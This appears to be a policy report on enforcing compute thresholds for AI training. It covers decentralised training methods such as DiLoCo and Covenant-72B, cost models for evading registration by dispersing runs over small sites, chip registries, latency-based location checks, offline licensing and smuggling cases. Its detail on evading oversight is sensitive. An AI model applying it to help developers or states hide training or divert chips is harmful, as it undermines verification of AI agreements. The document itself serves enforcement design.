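The customer in the Indonesian case had no need to split its computing between providers. One operator could see the whole cluster and presumably knew who was paying for it, but no rule required it to tell the US government. The 2024 proposal might not have helped either, because it covered American providers and their resellers, and the operator was an Indonesian company with its own servers.

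The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close this gap. It would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it also needs Senate approval and the president's signature. Four senators from both parties are sponsoring a Senate version. The gap evidently remained open in late June, when two House members introduced another bill to close it, the Cloud Security Act.

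According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the newer bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. This is very different from the scheme Heim and colleagues had in mind. Providers would break no rule by staying quiet, and reporting a customer may lose them a contract worth $100 million. The bill also suggests that providers did not already have a general duty to make such reports.

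The European Union's AI Act places its training compute duties on model developers. It does not require cloud companies to identify customers who train large models or to report how much computing they use. A separate EU energy law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for roughly 500 H100s, to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. A regulator could use these reports to find buildings where parts of a split run might be taking place, but they don't show who rented the chips.

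## Training spread over many small sites

A site with 16 H100s draws roughly 20 kilowatts, far less than the 500 kilowatts at which European data centres must report their energy use. If a developer could train a large model on hundreds of such sites linked by ordinary internet connections, energy reports and satellite images would reveal very little. This was impractical until recently because the chips in a training run had to exchange too much data. Researchers have since cut that data by a factor of 100 or more, and a loose network of contributors has used their methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters.

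### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and must average their corrections before each step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips have to update one another several times a second.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example of what this would mean over home internet. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). At 32 bits per parameter, sending one set of corrections and receiving another would take

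2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

Training the model took about 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years over that home connection. A single link inside a data centre is nearly 7,000 times faster, and a large data centre has thousands of links.

### Averaging less often

The obvious remedy is to exchange corrections less often. In local SGD, which the computer scientist Sebastian Stich described in 2018, each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites average their weights. If H is 100, the sites exchange a hundredth as much data. But the copies diverge between exchanges, and their average may be worse than any single copy.

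DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, deals with this better. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and takes H training steps on its own share of the data.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to get its total change.
3. The sites average their changes.
4. A second training procedure applies the average change to the shared weights, and every site starts again from the result.

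Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00. After 100 steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at another, an average decrease of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo also adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in the same direction moves further. Adding these earlier changes produced much better models than simple averaging. Epoch AI reports that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

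DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not its peak, because each site still sends all its changes at once and waits for the result. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues. It also uses fewer bits to send each change. Together, these methods cut the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of that for ordinary training.

Sites can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a training run in which each site sent 64 of every 4,096 changes. Each took 14 bits, including a label for its position, compared with 32 bits for each change in ordinary training. The saving was therefore

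(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146

All these methods make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each site trains at its own pace, and a central program combines whatever changes have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. Models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained this way on eight groups of chips performed about as well as conventionally trained models. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can keep running when some chips fail. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

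*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have trained it over the same links. Those links carried 2,000 to 5,000 Mbps, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works over home internet.

### What the copies lose by training apart

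Adding sites makes each operation less useful. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight in the original DiLoCo costs as much performance as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, 10,000 sites would need

1.5^(log 10,000 / log 8) ≈ 6

times as much compute as a single data centre. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate. It may well be too high for large models, because Douillard and colleagues found that the disadvantage shrinks as models grow.

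Memory is a separate problem, because each site has to hold a complete copy of the model. Pluralis Research avoids this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly, but Pluralis compressed these results by a factor of up to 100 and trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Toth and Oprisa tried to solve the same problem by training blocks separately. In their simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

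Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because each machine can generate attempts at tasks on its own, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 contributed machines to further train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They add that this may be due to the reinforcement learning itself rather than to spreading it over many machines.

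### One owner or many

Kryś and colleagues recommend using "distributed training" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised training" when members of a community contribute computers and no central body is in charge. People often confuse the two.

Large companies already train single models in more than one data centre, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Each site would average over 800 megawatts, about 80 times the size at which satellites start to find data centres. A monitor could easily see the sites but would also have to notice that they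 were working on the same model.

Decentralised networks are harder to govern because there may be nobody for a government to give orders to. If one machine leaves, the others carry on, so shutting down a single machine would not stop a dangerous training run. However, Kryś and colleagues found that every existing system still depended on some central coordination. Several start-ups aim to remove it, and the same researchers estimated in July 2025 that such companies had raised about $145 million.

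Covenant-72B came closer than earlier runs because anyone with suitable hardware could join. Contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network. A program tested whether each contributor's changes improved the model's predictions and rejected bad or copied work. An average of 24 contributors submitted changes each round, and the program accepted about 17. At least 70 took part over the whole run.

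"Suitable hardware" meant at least eight NVIDIA B200s, so the network was not made up of gaming PCs. Eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s. Each contributor's site would therefore have required registration under the strictest proposed treaty, which sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

The contributors' internet use would have been noticeable too. By the published compression ratio, each set of changes took up about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 other sets every 21 minutes requires an average of about 240 Mbps, several times the traffic in Rahman's simulated runs. (Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took only 70 seconds at no more than 500 Mbps, which doesn't fit these figures, so their limit may not apply to a contributor's whole connection.)

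### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, which its developers published in March 2026, is the largest decentralised model known. The table compares it with two earlier ones and with two models that large companies trained:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10^23 |
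| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | Not published | Not published | 6.6 × 10^25 (estimate) |

The figure for Consilience comes from the formula C = 6ND and covers the version that Lidin and colleagues tested. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B may not hold the record for compute. Covenant-72B used about a hundredth of the compute of the two company models and would have needed about 21 times as much as it used to reach the European threshold.

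Covenant-72B performs respectably for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on several other tests. Better training data may explain some of its success, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B therefore shows that decentralised training can produce a sound model but not one near the frontier.

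Epoch AI found that the compute in decentralised runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20× a year, while the largest runs of any kind grew 5× a year. If both trends continued, then

years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

In December 2025 the gap was a little over 1,000-fold, which would take five to five and a half years to close. Epoch AI doubts that such fast growth can last that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project of its kind, simulated proteins. At its peak speed it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work. The computers that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and concludes that they are unlikely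 to catch up this decade.

The compute used in decentralised training runs has recently grown more slowly than its long-run trend. Covenant-72B came out about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used 8 times the compute, which is growth of roughly 5× a year. Two models are little evidence, but at that rate decentralised runs would grow only as fast as frontier runs.

A legal threshold is easier for decentralised training to reach than the frontier, because the threshold is fixed. If training compute grew 20× a year from Covenant-72B, a decentralised run would reach 10^25 FLOP around March 2027 and 10^26 by the end of that year. At 5× a year, it would reach them in early 2028 and mid-2029.

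### What it would cost to stay below the registration limit

These networks publish their work and have no reason to hide. Rahman asked what a developer that did want to hide could achieve. He works at MIRI, whose researchers have proposed a treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. He simulated developers who kept every site below that limit and had 100 Mbps connections. His model estimates

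useful compute = operations performed × interval factor × compression factor × divergence factor

The interval factor reflects the loss from exchanging changes less often, which is usually 2 to 10%. Compression adds another 1% loss. The divergence factor matters most. It reflects copies learning different things from different data, and falls from 0.90 to 0.15 as the number of copies grows.

The table gives Rahman's estimates of the hardware cost, alongside the cost of a single cluster at the same chip prices, speed and utilisation. The last column gives the compute that an efficient single-site run would need to produce an equally good model.

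| Threshold (FLOP) | Many unregistered small sites | One cluster | Compute for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | About $1 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | About $10 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | About $100 million | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Spreading training over many small sites is cheap at the lowest threshold and extremely expensive at the highest. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost by more than 120, but improves the model only as much as tripling the compute normally would. Small sites can't hold a very large model, so the developer trains a medium-sized one on far more text than it can make good use of. Rahman notes that the last column is somewhat harsh, since developers often choose to train this way to get a model that is cheaper to run.

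The costs also assume a run of about two years. A run shouldn't last so long that a later one, with better chips and methods and more money, would overtake it. The longest sensible duration is

T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_spending)

where each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. At present rates of 1.37×, 3× and 3.5×, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that the treaty would slow these to 1.06×, 1.5× and 1.03×, which raises T to 740 days. He argues that runs of six months would also pass the thresholds. But the hardware in the table only just reaches them in two years, so a developer that wanted to finish in six months would need at least four times as much.

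These estimates come from a model and go far beyond the evidence. Rahman fitted the efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to up to 250 times more copies. He considers it well established that dispersed runs can pass the thresholds but warns that the exact figures become very uncertain above 10^26. He also assumes that the developer can find tens of trillions of tokens of good text and that every site reports on time. However, methods are improving. His first version assumed that sites could compress their changes by a factor of 16, and Covenant-72B was later trained with compression by a factor of 146.

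The $31 million figure looks believable to within a factor of a few, since it involves only about twenty times the compute of a run that people have already done. The $3.8 billion figure is much more speculative.

### Which countermeasures would work

Rahman rated six measures by how well they would work against private developers and against states:

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
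|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

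These are one researcher's judgements rather than measurements, but most of them are well reasoned. A registry works well because spreading training over many sites wastes computing power, so the developer has to obtain more chips than it would for a single cluster. At 10^25 FLOP, the cost is about three times as high. The registry's weakness is that it misses older chips that were never registered, which newer training methods can combine with other types.

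Limiting internet speeds to 10 Mbps would raise the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP with dispersed training from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a government would have to impose that limit on everybody, and a developer whose sites each contain hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily pay for a faster connection. Traffic monitoring fails because the training updates are encrypted and modest in volume.

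Whistleblower programmes suit dispersed runs well. Technicians have to install and repair machines at every site, so more sites mean more people who might talk. Rahman proposes rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. He says the Senate has already passed a bill that would reward reports of illegal chip exports. Such rewards are of little use against a foreign government that can threaten its own staff.

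Inspectors who find one site may learn from it where others are. But a run that uses the latest methods can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends visiting all the suspected sites at the same time. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B would take about $441 million of hardware, and Rahman adds that ordinary financial investigators could spot purchases on this scale.

### Limits based on memory

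The memory threshold is the newest of these ideas. Earlier rules and proposals defined a large cluster by its speed alone. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below the speed threshold and still hold a large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a second threshold to the proposed treaty, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

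Rahman calculates that this limit would reduce the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI wrote in April that the limit nearly doubles the cost, while Rahman's paper, published in May, gives an increase of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A determined developer would probably pay an extra 50%, so the limit's main benefit is that it forces the developer to use more sites, each of which needs premises and staff.

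The limit may also affect more people than Rahman suggests. He writes that standard servers with eight GPUs fall well below it. This is true of the H100 generation, but eight B200s have about 1,500 gigabytes of memory and exceed both limits. Any company that bought such a server would have to register it, and the number of registered sites would grow with each new generation of chips. Raising the limits would avoid this, but would also let a developer use larger hidden sites. Methods that train a model in separate blocks could make the memory limit less effective, though so far they work only on small models.

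### Isolation or dispersal

A developer can't combine the advantages of an air-gapped site with those of dispersal. Sites in a dispersed run have to keep exchanging changes, and an air-gapped site has no connection for doing so. Couriers with disks would be too slow for large sites, where 500 steps may take less than ten minutes. A state could lay private cables between its sites and keep them off the internet, but it would have to build and repair that network, and anyone who found one end of a cable could follow it to the other.

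Isolation therefore forces the developer to put all its chips in one place:

| | One air-gapped site | Many small connected sites |
|---|---|---|
| Outside network | None | Needed throughout the run |
| Power at each site | 10 MW for 10^25 FLOP in a month | About 20 kW |
| Chips needed | Fewest | About three times the cost at 10^25 FLOP, far more at 10^26 |
| Staff | One team, plus builders and suppliers | Technicians for every site |
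| Most useful evidence | Construction, cooling, power use, informants | Chip records, purchases, informants |

A developer that can spend two years on a training run doesn't need 10 megawatts. On the assumptions in Rahman's model, about 2,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in that time using 2 to 3 megawatts, and satellites might well miss a site drawing so little power. The hardware would cost about $100 million, compared with $3.8 billion for a dispersed run. If a government can wait that long and keep inspectors out of the building, a single site seems better than many small ones.

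Spreading a training run over many small sites makes it easier to deny. A hall with 2,000 unregistered chips is a violation whatever the chips are doing, but a site with 16 is legal on its own, so an inspector who finds one still has to prove that it belongs to something larger. The proposed treaty counts machines that work together over a network as one cluster, so the dispersed run would be just as illegal, but the evidence would be spread over hundreds of addresses.

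Both strategies require untracked chips. Buying thousands of them unnoticed for one site would be hard for a private developer, and buying the larger number needed for many small sites would be harder.

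## Tracking chips from factory to owner

A hidden data center and a scattered network of small sites both need advanced chips, which very few companies can make. Several researchers therefore prefer counting chips to searching for buildings. Hidden or dispersed sites are hard to find, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the activity that the rules cover. It recommends monitoring both, but treats chip tracking as the more reliable method.

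### A narrow supply chain

Koopmanschap and Barten describe four steps in making an AI chip that depend on a handful of firms:

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Building the machines that print the finest circuits, using extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, a Dutch company |
| Making advanced logic, the part of the chip that calculates | TSMC, for almost all of it |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
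| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | Mostly TSMC |

Under the proposal, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else. Any chip factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop production. If the tracking failed, governments could halt all AI chip production, which is feasible only because there are so few factories.

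If these controls worked, a verifier would need to search for hidden sites only once, to find the chips that existed before the agreement. Nobody can build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. That could change if dangerous models needed less computing power, since simpler chips would then be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a secret factory to remain easier to find than the small data centres it would supply.

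### From the factory to the scrapyard

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and someone would have to update it whenever one of these changed. A chip could drop out at any stage of its life:

| Stage | What the registry would record | How a chip could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Working and defective chips | The factory reports a good chip as defective |
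| Packaging | A serial number for each finished chip | A finished chip gets no entry |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server | Chips go missing from stock |
| Sale and shipping | Buyer and destination | The buyer is a front, or sends the goods on |
| Use | Address and condition | The owner moves the chip after an inspection |
| Resale and repair | New owner or replacement part | Nobody reports the sale, or a "faulty" chip still works |
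| Disposal | Proof of destruction | A chip recorded as scrap goes back into use |

The early stages of the supply chain are the easiest to monitor, because they happen in few places and suppliers' records can be checked against one another. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If memory makers delivered 5.5 million stacks for H100s and the registry listed only a million of the chips, half a million stacks would be unexplained, enough for 100,000 unlisted chips. After the sale, the chips are spread among thousands of owners, and no such check exists.

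Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking doesn't fundamentally fail at any cluster size, though they accept that stealing enough chips gets easier as the number needed falls. Small gaps in a registry matter more than they suggest. A registry that covered 99.9% of 20.2 million chips would miss 20,200 of them. That many H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in two weeks and 10^26 in under five months. At 99.99% coverage, the 2,020 missing chips could still perform 10^25 FLOP in five months. These are worst cases because they assume one operator has all the missing chips.

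### Chips with no known owner

No public registry like this exists. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

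Epoch AI does not follow individual chips, but estimates total sales, mostly from chip companies' revenue, and divides them among buyers using company statements and analysts' reports. For example, it assigns Microsoft about 21% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in 2025 and uses that share to estimate how many chips Microsoft bought. Some of the chips counted this way may still have been with server assemblers, since NVIDIA can record a sale before the final customer receives anything.

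An untraced chip isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch's charts put Tesla in the "other" category, though Tesla is a known owner. A small cloud company could publicly advertise its chips for rent and still not appear by name in them.

Epoch's figures show who owns chips but not where they are, so a chip with a known owner can also be hidden. Epoch leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, so it probably counts many of them under "other", where the first buyer would appear.

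Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in three days, although the missing chips are presumably spread among many owners. The limit holds only if known owners are hiding nothing, which may be a reasonable assumption for a listed American company but not for a state that has been preparing to evade an agreement.

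### Can a chip prove where it is?

Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any chips. This needs no new technology, but the operator has to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, the chip could prove its approximate location remotely.

Satellite navigation is a poor way to do this. Liberal.gr's *Μπορεί η «επαλήθευση τοποθεσίας» να σταματήσει το λαθρεμπόριο στα τσιπ Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης;* explains that GPS signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are too easy to fake. Some experts prefer to time the chip's replies instead. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay:

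maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond (ms). If the reply arrives after 1 ms, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a verifier who can't rule out a radio link has to allow for 150 kilometres.

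How fast the reply must be depends on how far away the border is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the closest part of China, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark over fibre within 10 ms can't be in China. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a 2 ms reply there, which would put the chip within 200 kilometres, wouldn't show which side of the border it was on.

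A fast reply is good evidence that whatever answered is nearby, because an owner can add delay but can't remove it. A slow reply proves little. Cables take indirect routes and busy networks add delay, so a chip in the next building could look 1,000 kilometres away.

The secret key is the weak point, because if someone extracted it, another device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem.

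Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route location signals through intermediate servers. This would defeat a check based on internet addresses, but not one based on timing, because the detour delays the reply. Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

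NVIDIA already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. Software on the server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is only about 0.5% of Epoch's 20.2 million chips.

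The tool works on the H100's generation of chips, but only chips from the two newer generations can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how audits will check locations.

### When a chip doesn't answer

Air-gapped chips can't reply to a landmark, but neither can chips that are broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a strict firewall. A missing reply is therefore evidence of diversion only to the extent that lawful chips normally reply.

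Suppose a country exports a million chips and smugglers divert 10,000 of them, none of which respond to checks. If 5% of the lawful chips also fail to respond, that adds 49,500 chips, and only 17% of all unresponsive chips are diverted. If owners had to register offline sites and explain any failure to respond, the share of lawful chips with unexplained failures might fall to 0.5%. Diverted chips would then make up about 67% of the unexplained cases.

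It is more suspicious when all 500 chips in an order stop reporting in the same week than when one does, because that many faults are unlikely to happen together. But the owner may have disconnected the building. Investigators also wouldn't know where the chips had gone, so they would have to start with the last recorded owner.

The practical way to check lawful air-gapped sites is to count their chips in person. Governments and banks have good reasons to keep some machines offline, and a rule that treated all such owners as smugglers would be hard to defend. Refusing both remote checks and visits is much stronger grounds for suspicion than keeping machines offline.

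### Licences that expire

Offline licensing would make silence costly for the owner, because the chip would stop working unless somebody renewed its licence. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which each chip has a usage allowance that shrinks as it computes. A renewal could work like this:

1. The chip produces a fresh random number.
2. The owner sends the number to the licensing authority, by carrying it out of the building if the site is air-gapped.
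3. The authority checks that the owner is complying with the rules, then signs a licence for that number and a set amount of computing.
4. The chip verifies the signature and adds to its allowance. An old licence won't work again, because it carries the wrong number.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops.

The allowance limits how much computation stolen chips can perform. One H100 running at 40% utilisation for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If smugglers took 10,000 chips just after a 90-day renewal, they could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP before the chips stopped, about three times the European threshold. A seven-day allowance would reduce this to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but every lawful owner would have to renew each week.

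Petrie's design spreads the licence check over as many as 10,000 small circuits, so that disabling one wouldn't free the whole chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so the chip has room for them.

Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. They would not work on most chips already sold, which lack the necessary circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate security processor that engineers might be able to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing. But someone would need physical access to each chip to install it, which would not be possible for smuggled chips.

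Licensing also lets the authority shut down a customer's data centre by withholding renewals. A foreign government might reasonably refuse to run hospitals or military systems on such chips, especially if a rival held the signing key.

### Smuggling to China

The best evidence of how chips escape oversight comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Ansari notes that the controls alone provide no way to check what happens to a chip after it is sold.

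Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Trade figures also suggest that the traffic is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common between countries' trade records.

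Court cases suggest that most losses happen after the sale. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company and accused him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Prosecutors say he told manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, and with eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in five weeks. This is a rough estimate because some of the chips were older A100s.

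Another case shows how a physical count can fail. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that compliance staff at the server maker Super Micro recorded 2,107 servers at a customer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were dummies, that the real ones had already gone to China, and that a broker and others swapped serial-number labels before a government inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant.

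If the allegations are true, inspectors can't verify a registry just by counting boxes and reading labels. Asking each chip to sign a fresh random number would expose a dummy, but this requires that the chip have a protected key and that its owner be willing to switch the chip on.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would now need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. New rules on remote access are also meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips abroad, as INF Tech did in Indonesia.

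According to Mondaq, the operator of a data centre that houses other people's servers can be liable under American law for diverted chips in its building, even if the operator is foreign. Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The inventory option could matter for air-gapped sites. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026.

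Supporters have since attached the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to it on 3 December 2026. The Act was likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it. It covers exports and would not create a registry of chips inside the United States.

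The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report illegal exports. They would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, and employers could not punish them for reporting. Officials would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the bill passed the Senate and went to the House, where it does not appear to have had a final vote. If it isn't law when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

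The two bills would work well together. Location checks can reveal that chips are missing, while a warehouse worker or an accountant may know who took them. Rewards also work for chips that are too old to report their location.

### Chips made outside the chain

A registry that begins at TSMC doesn't cover chips made elsewhere. The most important of these are Huawei's Ascend chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to Chinese customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, states that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The column gives no source for these figures. If they are right and each chip is only half as fast as an H100, the chips shipped in those six months could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

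The column argues that export restrictions encourage this growth. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. Customers who fear tracking or remote shutdown might turn to Huawei in the same way. The warning is fair, but China has its own reasons to replace American chips, and a location check burdens a buyer much less than a ban. The United States also probably couldn't track chips at all without accepting some risk of losing customers.

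China's factories aren't secret, so a treaty could put inspectors in them as well as in TSMC's. China would have to agree, and would presumably demand equal access to the chips that American companies use. Without a treaty, the United States can track only chips that depend on American technology or on its allies' factories, and each year of Chinese production adds to the number of chips it can't track.

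Most proposals also exclude consumer graphics cards, but older data-centre chips are a more immediate gap. They can still train models long after newer chips have replaced them, and a registry that starts with new production won't list them unless their owners report them or inspectors find them.

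## What the limits mean for rules based on computing power

A rule based on training compute works only if someone can detect violations, and detection gets harder as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of training compute or the cluster size at which a measure stops working. For satellite images, they put it at roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

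Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks. Governments have to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure that all new chips go to monitored data centres, and find any chips that are already hidden. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on the monitored data centres. They argue that the search for hidden chips fails first as the threshold falls. The agreement then fails too, because monitors see only the chips that operators choose to show them.

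### Does the search for hidden chips fail first?

Inside a monitored data centre, a lower threshold makes little technical difference, because inspectors watch every chip, no matter how few are needed to break the rules. It does make enforcement more expensive, since more operators could break them. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power if they can't establish what the chips are doing, and governments can stop production of new chips at the few factories that make them. Neither step helps with a hidden cluster, because it already has its chips and nobody knows which building to disconnect.

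Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning is sound, but they compare the tasks by different standards. They judge the control of known sites and new chips by how well a complete system would work, including drastic steps that governments would rarely take, but they judge the search by methods that exist now. The control of new chips is already failing, as the smuggling to China shows, and checks inside known data centres aren't ready. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore show which task gets harder fastest as thresholds fall, which may not be the task that governments do worst today.

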